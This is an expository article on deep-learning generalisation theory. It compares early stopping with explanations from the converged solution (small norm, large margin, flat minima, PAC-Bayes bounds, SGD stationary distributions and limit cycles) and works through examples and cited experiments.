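# Why the final solution of gradient descent cannot alone explain generalisation: early stopping and convergence compared

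## Gradient descent, the generalisation gap and early stopping

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's performance on examples that were not used in its training. A program trained on 50,000 labelled photographs is useful only if it can also label new ones. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems, learn by gradient descent. This procedure starts with random values for the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes them in many small steps to reduce the errors on the training examples. Training can continue until those errors have almost disappeared, or it can end sooner, which is called early stopping.

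A network whose training is stopped early often does about as well on new examples as on its training examples, whereas the same network trained to the end does much better on its training examples. From this, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) concluded in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that the nature of the final solution cannot be the ultimate explanation of generalisation. Judging whether they are right depends partly on not confusing the size of this performance gap with the quality of the model.

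### Loss, steps and epochs

A loss function gives each prediction a number that is small when the prediction is good and large when it is bad. The usual loss for predicting a quantity is squared loss, half the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. For a yes-or-no question, it is logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *s* is the model's score, positive for yes and negative for no, and *y* is the true label, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Classifiers with more than two classes use cross-entropy, which extends logistic loss. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples.

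The gradient of the training loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small move in the opposite direction lowers the loss. With *m* training examples, and *g_i*(*w*) for the gradient of the loss on example *i* alone, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i(w_t)$$

where *w_t* stands for the weights after *t* steps and η is the step size, or learning rate.

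Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts the value *w* whatever the input, and the true values of its two training examples are 1 and 3. Under squared loss the two gradients are *w* − 1 and *w* − 3. At *w* = 0 they average −2, so a step size of 0.5 takes *w* to 1. The next steps take it to 1.5 and 1.75, and it approaches 2, where the two gradients are +1 and −1 and cancel. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. Such a point need not be a good one, because the gradient is also zero at a maximum, as Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, every stationary point is a global minimum, but the training loss of a neural network is in general not convex, so its stationary points are not guaranteed to be global minima.

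Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example at every step, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch or, in the simplest version, a single example. One pass over the whole training set is an epoch, so 50,000 examples in batches of 100 make 500 steps per epoch, compared with one for the full-batch method. The estimates are noisy. In the example above, a batch of one at *w* = 2 gives a gradient of +1 or −1 and never 0, so SGD leaves the stationary point as soon as it gets there. For bowl-shaped quadratic losses, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* proves that SGD with a fixed step size quickly approaches a ball around the minimum. A smaller step size gives a smaller ball but slower progress, which is one reason practitioners start with large steps and reduce them during training.

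Theorists often remove both the noise and the jumps by using full-batch descent and letting the step size shrink towards zero. In this limit, called gradient flow, the weights follow a smooth curve *w*(*t*) in continuous time, with d*w*/d*t* = −∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the training loss. A run of 1,000 steps at step size 0.01 corresponds roughly to time *t* = 10.

### Training loss, test loss and the gap

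The test loss is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source as the training examples. The generalisation gap, or simply the gap, is the test loss minus the training loss. Each of these has a value at every moment of training, and Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, define them that way, as functions of the time *t* along a gradient flow. A rearrangement of the definition gives

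**test loss = training loss + generalisation gap**

In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht call this identity both tautological and important, because once optimisation has made the training loss small, only the gap is left to worry about. Before that point, both terms matter. Here are three invented checkpoints from one training run of a ten-class image classifier.

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
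|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.25 | 2.26 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, about 2.30, so the early checkpoint is hardly better than guessing. It has by far the smallest generalisation gap because the network has learned almost nothing from its training examples, and so almost nothing specific to them. The middle checkpoint has a gap twenty times as large but is the best model of the three.

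The test loss rises only when the gap grows by more than the training loss falls. Between the middle and the late checkpoint, the gap grows by 0.73 and the training loss falls by 0.58, so the test loss rises by 0.15. If the gap had grown by only 0.40 with the same fall in training loss, the test loss would have fallen to 0.62, and the late model would have been the best, with a gap three times that of the middle one.

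### Fitting random labels

Classical learning theory gave a reason to expect a small generalisation gap, provided that the family of models had low enough capacity, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting any possible training sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem. Training error is guaranteed to be close to true error, for every model in the family and whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. If a low-capacity family fits the data well, the fit is unlikely to be an accident.

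Modern networks are very flexible. A network is overparameterised when it has enough weights to fit its training examples exactly, even with random labels. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* numbers each. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and cropped its 50,000 training images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours. The formula gives about 102,000 weights for that set, and the version of the Inception image network they trained on it had 1.65 million.

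That a network could fit anything does not show that gradient descent would ever make it do so. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again, without retuning the step sizes or any other setting. Random labels have no connection with the images, so there was nothing to learn, and one might have expected training to stall. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with no explicit regularisation, that is, with none of the usual devices for limiting overfitting:

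| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | real | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Inception | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | real | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | real | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. On ImageNet, which has almost 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% accuracy on the test images. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

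The real-label and random-label runs used the same architecture, number of weights, optimiser and step sizes, so these alone cannot explain why the gap was small in one run and enormous in the other. Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either. Inception scored 89.05% on real labels with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero), and still scored 85.75% without them.

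People still disagree about how much this experiment overturned. A forum post from ten years later, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, treats it as the moment when people lost optimism about explaining networks by the simplicity of the family they belong to. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues, in contrast, that much of the puzzling behaviour also occurs outside deep learning and that decades-old frameworks can explain it. The original experiments support the first part of this argument. Zhang and colleagues also used a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, to fit the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits exactly, and its test error was only 1.2%.

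When a network can fit its training set in countless ways, the training data alone do not determine the model. Some of the perfect fits generalise very badly. One could build such a model on purpose by fitting the real training labels together with random labels on the test images. This leaves the question of why training finds a model that generalises. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some fitting solutions rather than others, without any explicit penalty, its implicit bias. Chatterjee and Zielinski also ask which property of a data set controls the generalisation gap when everything else stays fixed, and they stress that this question concerns the gap and not the test loss.

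When labels are noisy, a model can have a large generalisation gap and still be close to the best possible model. Suppose the noise makes even the best possible classifier err on 10% of fresh examples. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a model that interpolates has no training errors, so its gap in error rate is at least ten percentage points, however many examples it trained on.

### Early stopping in practice

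Early stopping needs a validation set, which is labelled data that is not used in the gradient steps. The practitioner measures the loss on it after each epoch and saves the weights whenever that loss reaches a new low. The usual stopping rule, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes it, is a patience criterion, which ends training once the validation error has failed to fall by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs. If the validation loss runs 0.90, 0.70, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, 0.62 and the patience is three epochs, training ends after the seventh epoch and the practitioner goes back to the weights from the fourth. The rule waits several epochs because validation loss is noisy and one bad epoch may mean nothing.

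The final test needs examples that were not used to choose the stopping point. The lowest point of a bumpy error curve is partly luck, so if the test set is used to choose when to stop, the test result at that point will look too good. Zhang and colleagues attach this warning to their own figures. On ImageNet without regularisation, their network peaked at 63.16% test accuracy during training and finished at 59.80%, and they call the difference only a potential gain from early stopping. They saw no gain on CIFAR-10.

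Label noise seems to explain much of this variation. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, so stopping at the right time can let a network learn the correct labels without fitting the wrong ones. According to Dive into Deep Learning, early stopping is crucial where labels are noisy or inherently variable, as in predicting which patients will die, but brings little benefit where the classes are cleanly separable, as with cats and dogs.

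Early stopping selects the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, regardless of the generalisation gap. In the invented run above, it would select the middle checkpoint, although the early one had a much smaller gap.

### What "trained to convergence" means

A converged solution is the model that training approaches if it runs without limit. A linear model with squared loss has such a solution. When the weights outnumber the examples, infinitely many settings of the weights typically fit the data perfectly, and all of them are stationary points. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the smallest sum of squared weights). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* before turning to a harder case.

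The harder case is logistic loss on linearly separable data, where some weighting of the inputs puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary. Take one weight *w* and one training example with input 1 and label +1. The loss is log(1 + e^(−*w*)), about 0.0067 at *w* = 5 and 0.000045 at *w* = 10. Increasing *w* always lowers the loss, and the gradient is never zero. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in the general case too, no finite stationary point exists, the training loss tends to zero, and the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Only the direction of the weight vector, which determines the yes-or-no decisions, converges. Its limit is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

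Gradient descent approaches its limiting direction very slowly. After *t* steps the loss shrinks like 1/*t*, but for almost all data sets the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold and the distance only by about half. In experiments on classifiers, "converged" often means 100% training accuracy or a very small training loss, and a model at that stage can still be far from its limiting direction.

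Growing weights also distort the gap. In the one-weight example, suppose one in a hundred fresh examples has the label −1. The model misclassifies it, with a loss of about 5 when *w* = 5 and about 10 when *w* = 10. The average test loss rises from 0.057 to 0.100 and the gap widens, but the model's decisions don't change and its error rate stays at 1%.

End-point explanations attribute good generalisation to a property of the converged solution or of the long-run behaviour of SGD, while path explanations attribute it to what happens at each step of training, regardless of when training ends.

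## Explanations from the solution reached: small norm, large margin and flat minima

An explanation based on the final solution has to show which solution training approaches and why such a model should do well on new examples. If it does both, a theorist can study one model instead of a whole training run.

### Small norm in linear regression

The simplest case is linear regression with more weights than examples. The model predicts *w·x*, and the gradient of the squared loss on example *i* is (*w·x_i* − *y_i*)*x_i*, a multiple of the input *x_i*. Every step of gradient descent or SGD therefore adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the span of the inputs, the set of all such combinations, however long training lasts.

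Suppose training ends at a solution *ŵ* that fits every example, and let *w′* be any other solution that does. The difference *v* = *w′* − *ŵ* changes no training prediction, so *v·x_i* = 0 for every *i*. That puts *v* at right angles to every training input, and so to *ŵ*, which is a combination of them. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

$$\|w'\|^2 = \|\hat{w}\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

so every other fitting solution has a larger norm. Zhang and colleagues made this point about SGD, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) proves it for both SGD and gradient descent.

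A toy data set from Chatterjee and Zielinski shows why the least-norm solution might generalise well. After sign changes that make no difference, each of its four training examples has the label 1, a private feature that is 1 only for that example, and a common feature that is 1 for all of them. A model fits the data if each private weight and the common weight add up to 1. A model with private weights of 1 and a common weight of 0 does this, with a squared norm of 4, but it predicts 0 for a new example, whose label is also 1. The least-norm solution has private weights of 0.2 and a common weight of 0.8, because the common weight adds to the norm once but helps to fit all four examples. Its squared norm is 0.8 and it predicts 0.8 for the new example.

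*Patterns, predictions, and actions* turns this into a general guarantee. Let *w_m* be the least-norm fit to the first *m* examples, and let *R* be the length of the longest input. Both *w_m* and *w_{m+1}* fit the first *m* examples, so by the same right-angle argument the squared norm grows by exactly the squared length of *w_{m+1}* − *w_m*. The error of *w_m* on the next, unseen example is (*w_{m+1}* − *w_m*)·*x_{m+1}*, which is at most *R* times that length. Hence

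$$(y_{m+1} - w_m\cdot x_{m+1})^2 \le R^2\left(\|w_{m+1}\|^2 - \|w_m\|^2\right)$$

Summed over a growing data set, the right-hand side comes to *R*²‖*w_n*‖². If the norm levels off as data accumulate, the average squared error on the next example shrinks like 1/*n*. In the toy data set, extended to *n* examples, the squared norm is *n*/(*n* + 1), which stays below 1. Without the common feature, the squared norm is *n*, and the bound on the average squared error is 1, the same error as a model that always predicts 0.

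The end-point explanation therefore works for linear regression, at least mathematically, but critics question how much it explains. Zhang and colleagues compared two least-norm fits to the MNIST digits. Preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error, so the model with the smaller norm performed worse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because preprocessing also changes the inputs, and the bound above depends on *R* as well as on the norm. Still, the comparison shows that the norm alone does not measure a model's quality.

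The result also depends on the starting point. Gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the training inputs, so from a non-zero start it ends at the fitting solution nearest to that start, which need not have a small norm. Even the smallest norm among the fitting solutions may be large. In the toy example it is small because the examples share a feature. A small norm therefore needs its own explanation, which in this example lies partly in the individual steps of training and partly in the data.

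### Large margin in classification

For classifiers, the maximum-margin solution plays the part that the least-norm solution plays in regression, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In full, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues is that for any linearly separable data set, under logistic loss, with a small enough fixed step size and from any starting point, the weights after *t* steps are

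$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here *ŵ* is the vector of smallest norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(*t*) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than log log *t*. The first term eventually becomes much larger than the remainder, so the direction of the weights approaches that of *ŵ*, the maximum-margin direction.

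This happens because the gradient of the logistic loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly like e^(−*s*) once the example's score *s* is large. For two training examples with scores of 5 and 10, the gradient on the first is about 150 times larger than the gradient on the second. If the weights double, the scores become 10 and 20 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of the weights. The weights become a positive combination of these examples, a property that characterises the maximum-margin solution.

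Unlike in linear regression, the limit here does not depend on the starting point, which helps the end-point view. This result also gives a reason to keep training. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period, so the gap between training and validation loss almost tripled. They recommend using the validation error instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop.

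The theorem concerns linear models, and the network experiment only shows similar behaviour. Lyu and Li (2020) extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026), an essay on the role of ideas in machine-learning research, cites their finding that margins on MNIST and CIFAR keep growing after the network has fitted the training set.

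However, the limit depends on the optimiser. On a small data set where gradient descent approached the maximum-margin boundary, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, also reached zero training error but settled on a different boundary. Practical training can also stop far short of the limit. Qiao and Wang (2025) observe in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that none of these results gives a generalisation bound when the labels are noisy, a setting in which the maximum-margin solution can noticeably harm generalisation.

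### Flat minima and PAC-Bayes bounds

The limit of training can rarely be described so simply for deep networks trained with squared loss or cross-entropy. For these networks, the most popular explanation based on the final solution is the shape of the loss around that solution. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that networks generalise well when they reach a flat minimum, a wide region of weights with nearly the same low training loss. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they found that large-batch training led to sharper minima and worse test results.

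*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the intuition for why flat minima generalise, which is that the loss on fresh data looks like a randomly perturbed version of the training loss. Suppose the training loss near its minimum is ½λ*w*², where λ is the curvature, and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. At the training minimum, the test loss is then 0.005 if λ = 1 and 0.5 if λ = 100. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, usually called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) connects flatness to margins. If a small change in the weights moves the class boundary across training points, the loss jumps, so a sharp minimum tends to have its boundary close to the data.

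PAC-Bayes bounds make the intuition precise. They apply to a randomised model, which draws its weights from a distribution each time it makes a prediction, and they bound its gap by how far this distribution is from one that the theorist fixed before seeing the data. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread σ, one centred on the trained weights *w* and the other on *w*₀. For a loss between 0 and 1 and *n* training examples, the bound is then roughly

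$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\log(n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. At a flat minimum one can add a lot of noise to the weights without raising the training loss, so σ can be large. With *n* = 50,000 and weights at a distance of 10 from *w*₀, a spread of 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.22. A spread of 0.01 gives about 2.2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) took the weights that SGD had found as a starting point, optimised a PAC-Bayes bound from there, and obtained a meaningful guarantee for a network with many more weights than training examples. It falls short of explaining the full size of the effect, and it leaves open whether SGD must always produce solutions with the structure that the bound exploits.

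### The 2/η limit

A step size limits how sharp a resting place can be. On the loss ½λ*w*², the gradient is λ*w*, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature. The weight shrinks towards the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At λ = 15 the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but converges. At λ = 25 the factor is −1.5, so a weight of 0.01 becomes −0.015, then 0.0225, and keeps moving away from the minimum. With many weights, the same applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is at most 2/η.

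*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when standard networks learn CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. The step size therefore largely determines how sharp the final model is. Limits for SGD are at least as strict. According to *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), an overparameterised minimum that is stable under SGD must have a Hessian trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues, of at most 2/η. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) adds that smaller batches can only lower the stability threshold, but that at moderate batch sizes it is very close to that of gradient descent. The survey *Towards a Mathematical Understanding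 of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a run on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, that switched from gradient descent to SGD near the end. The weights left the minimum they had been approaching and settled at another with a slightly lower test error.

In some models, theorists can prove that flat solutions generalise well. The tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) collects several examples. In matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a simple matrix from a limited number of measurements, the flattest solutions recover the true matrix exactly, given enough random measurements. In another example, a network with 1,000 hidden units is trained to fit a curve to 30 noisy points under squared loss. Larger step sizes produce simpler curves with fewer linear pieces. Every solution that passes through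 all the noisy points is provably sharp, so a large step size keeps gradient descent from settling on any of them.

The theorem for this curve-fitting network covers every setting of the weights with curvature below 2/η, whether or not the gradient is zero there. It therefore also applies to a model stopped early, which is unusual for a result about the end point of training. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it means that an argument from flatness need not depend on convergence.

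### Objections to flatness

In linear regression, flatness cannot explain why some solutions predict far better than others. The Hessian of the squared loss is the average of *x_i x_i*ᵀ over the training examples, which does not depend on the weights. Every solution therefore has the same curvature, as Zhang and colleagues noted.

In deep networks, minima that give the same function can have different curvature. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) considers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If one multiplies the weights entering such a unit by a positive number α and divides those leaving it by α, every prediction stays the same. Take one unit with incoming weight *a* and outgoing weight *b*, and one training example with input 1 and label 1. The loss is ½(*ab* − 1)², and at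 any minimum with positive weights, where *ab* = 1, the sharpness is *a*² + *b*². It is 2 at *a* = *b* = 1 and 100.01 at *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, though the function is the same. The squared norm of the weights is also *a*² + *b*², so a simple explanation from small norms has the same problem. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region does not help either, because Dinh and colleagues proved that for networks with one hidden layer this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is all zeros.

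Rescaling does affect where gradient descent can settle. With a step size of 0.1, it can settle at *a* = *b* = 1 but not at *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. But since the two versions make the same predictions, ruling out one of them does not improve generalisation. The 2/η limit excludes a bad function only if every rescaled version of that function is too sharp. The curve-fitting theorem proves this for squared loss.

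Under logistic loss that argument fails. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the curvature is about 0.0066 at *w* = 5 and 0.000045 at *w* = 10, because the loss flattens out as the model becomes more confident. Qiao and Wang proved that the same happens in a two-layer ReLU network that takes a single number as input. For *n* evenly spaced training points with any labels, some setting of the weights fits every label with score γ and has sharpness of order at most (*n*²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 100 points and a score of 30, that expression is about 0.00000003. Such a solution is almost perfectly flat, yet it overfits badly if the labels are noisy. Dinh and colleagues had shown only that sharp solutions can generalise. Qiao and Wang also proved that, where the true label probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, flat solutions that have trained successfully come near the best possible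 test loss, under assumptions that exclude the overconfident fits.

Researchers have answered the rescaling objection with measures that rescaling does not change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a generalisation bound from one such measure, though the bound's constant grows with the square of the dimension. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds that existing bounds based on the stability of minima remain sensitive to rescaling and are not tight for arbitrary networks.

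### Whether flatness or norm predicts the gap

The new measures also made a fairer experiment possible. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 ten times under each of several conditions, with matched starting weights and data order. One condition used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima by lowering the highest loss near the current weights. Another augmented the data with random rotations and crops of the images. For both sharpness measures below, a higher number means a sharper minimum.

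| Condition | Test accuracy (%) | Gap in accuracy (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0 | 28.1 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 27.9 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks had the largest generalisation gap and the lowest test accuracy, and the sharpest had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy. The confidence effect that Qiao and Wang analysed may explain part of this. The unregularised networks fitted their training images perfectly, whereas those with augmentation and SAM reached only about 98% training accuracy. Under cross-entropy, a very confident fit has almost no curvature. Among the unregularised networks, flatter ones tended to have smaller gaps. So flatness may still be useful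 for ranking models trained in the same way, but it cannot explain why augmentation helps.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows more clearly that sharpness can rise without overfitting. They trained a small network to tell apart two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Sharpness rose as the gap shrank, but the network still classified every test point correctly at every distance. Sharpness seems to reflect how tightly the class boundary has to fit between the points. Memorising random labels requires a very tight boundary, but so do some problems on which a network generalises well.

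Norm-based measures can also fail to track test error. The path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route through a network, does not change under the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, measured it for a ResNet-50 trained on small samples of FashionMNIST. With SGD at a step size of 0.01, the path norm was around 100,000. Switching to Adam at the same step size lowered it to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's step size to 0.001 raised it back above 100,000, while the test error barely changed. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted the whole training set, falling with SGD and rising with Adam. A widely respected PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is by far the hardest of the three.

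More refined measures of flatness may do better. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, replace the largest eigenvalue with a soft rank, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably. They show that the soft rank accurately estimates the expected generalisation gap if the network is calibrated and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. A network is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For uncalibrated networks, the estimate remains reliable as long as they are not too overconfident.

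Zhang and Louis found one quantity that tracked both the difficulty of the data set and the fall in test error with more data. It is a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. The bound ignores the optimiser, so it cannot reflect any effect of the training procedure. It also does not use the trained weights, so its success does not support an explanation based on the particular solution that training reaches.

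## Explanations from how SGD behaves at the end: limit cycles and stationary distributions

Norm, margin and flatness all describe a single point that training might converge to, but SGD with a constant step size often keeps moving. Some theorists have therefore tried to explain good generalisation by which regions of weight space SGD keeps visiting after the training loss levels off.

### The long-run spread of one weight

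Take the loss ½λ*w*² again, and suppose that each gradient estimate is λ*w* plus a random error ξ with mean zero and variance *s*². One step of SGD is then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

Each step shrinks the weight by the factor 1 − ηλ, as in full-batch descent, and then adds a fresh random push of variance η²*s*². If *V* is the variance of the weight, the next step turns it into (1 − ηλ)²*V* + η²*s*². Setting this equal to *V* gives the variance at which the two effects balance:

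$$V = \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2} = \frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

The balance exists only if ηλ is below 2, the same limit on sharpness as before. For Gaussian errors, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that, from any starting point, the weight's distribution approaches a Gaussian with this variance, centred on the minimum. This is called a stationary distribution because further steps leave it unchanged, even though the weight itself keeps moving.

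The one-weight model with true values 1 and 3, trained on batches of one, has λ = 1 and *s*² = 1. With a step size of 0.1, its long-run variance is about 0.053, so the weight fluctuates around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

The influence of the starting point fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is ten steps when η = 0.1 and λ = 1. In a direction with λ = 0.001, it takes about ten thousand steps, and the eventual variance is 50. After 1,000 steps, the steep direction has long been in equilibrium, but the shallow one still has 90% of its starting displacement and only 18% of its eventual variance. A run can therefore end long before equilibrium, which is one reason early stopping counts against explanations based on equilibrium behaviour.

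At equilibrium the average extra training loss is λ*V*/2, about 0.025 in both directions. This extra loss is roughly proportional to the step size, so a smaller step size lowers the plateau. For non-quadratic losses, the centre of the distribution also shifts away from the minimum by an amount proportional to the step size, as *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) notes.

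A stationary distribution could favour good models if they lie in wide low-loss regions. Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss has two valleys of equal depth and similar shape, one ten times as wide as the other. If the noise has the same strength everywhere, the weight spends ten times as long in the wide valley at equilibrium. With many weights, the advantage multiplies across directions. This gives the flat-minima view a mechanism, provided that training lasts long enough for the weights to move between valleys.

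### Uneven noise and limit cycles

The best-known theory of this kind comes from Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They approximate SGD by a continuous random process and show that, at equilibrium, the distribution of the weights minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\Phi(w)] - \frac{\eta}{2b}\,H$$

where *b* is the batch size and *H* is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The function Φ, which they call the potential, depends on the data and the architecture but not on the step size or batch size. The ratio η/*b* thus sets how strongly SGD favours spread-out solutions. This fits the common practice of raising the step size in proportion to the batch size.

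Φ equals the training loss only if the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction. Suppose two weights both have curvature 1, but the noise variance is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. By the formula above, the second weight's long-run variance is 100 times larger. Moving either weight by the same distance raises the training loss equally, but SGD moves the second weight that far much more often, as if the loss were 100 times flatter in that direction.

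Uneven noise can also make the weights circulate. Suppose the noise tends to push two weights up or down together, and the loss is steep in the first and shallow in the second. After a push, the gradient returns the first weight to its minimum quickly and the second slowly. The pair moves out along a diagonal and returns by another route, so on average it circulates. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops, if the stationary distribution is unique and the circulating part of the motion has no sources or sinks. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the weights keep travelling round. In a two-weight example they built by hand, strong circulation led to a cycle around a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

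They then measured the noise in small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The noise was extremely uneven, and the rank of its covariance matrix, which counts the directions in which it acts, was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and discarded the data from the first 1,000. Random jitter would contain all frequencies equally, but the changes in the weights from epoch to epoch had stronger slow components. The weights also stayed correlated over long periods, and the full gradient shrank only about threefold.

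These measurements show slow, partly regular motion, but not a closed loop. The long correlations are weak evidence for circulation, because a weight with λ = 0.001 stays correlated for thousands of steps even without circulation.

The link to generalisation is weaker still, since it rests on an analogy. Chaudhari and others had earlier designed training methods that smooth the loss to find wide low-loss regions, and these methods generalised well. Like SGD with uneven noise, they keep the weights away from many of the minima of the original loss, so Chaudhari and Soatto infer that SGD generalises well for the same reason. They add that small batches and large steps strengthen the effect and tend to improve generalisation. But both settings also change the sharpness limit, and small batches increase the number of steps per epoch. None of their experiments compares the generalisation gap with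 and without loops.

Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that practitioners train deep networks for only a few epochs, but argue that SGD reaches its steady state quickly when batches are small or steps are large. The one-weight arithmetic makes this doubtful for the flattest directions. A direction with λ = 0.001 would settle in ten steps only with a step size of 100, but a direction with λ = 1 becomes unstable at a step size of 2. Chaudhari's later work with Yang instead gives an equation for the generalisation gap at each moment of training.

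### Whether trained networks stop moving

Part of the theory has held up well, since the weights of large networks do keep changing after the loss levels off. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the distance from the starting weights kept growing.

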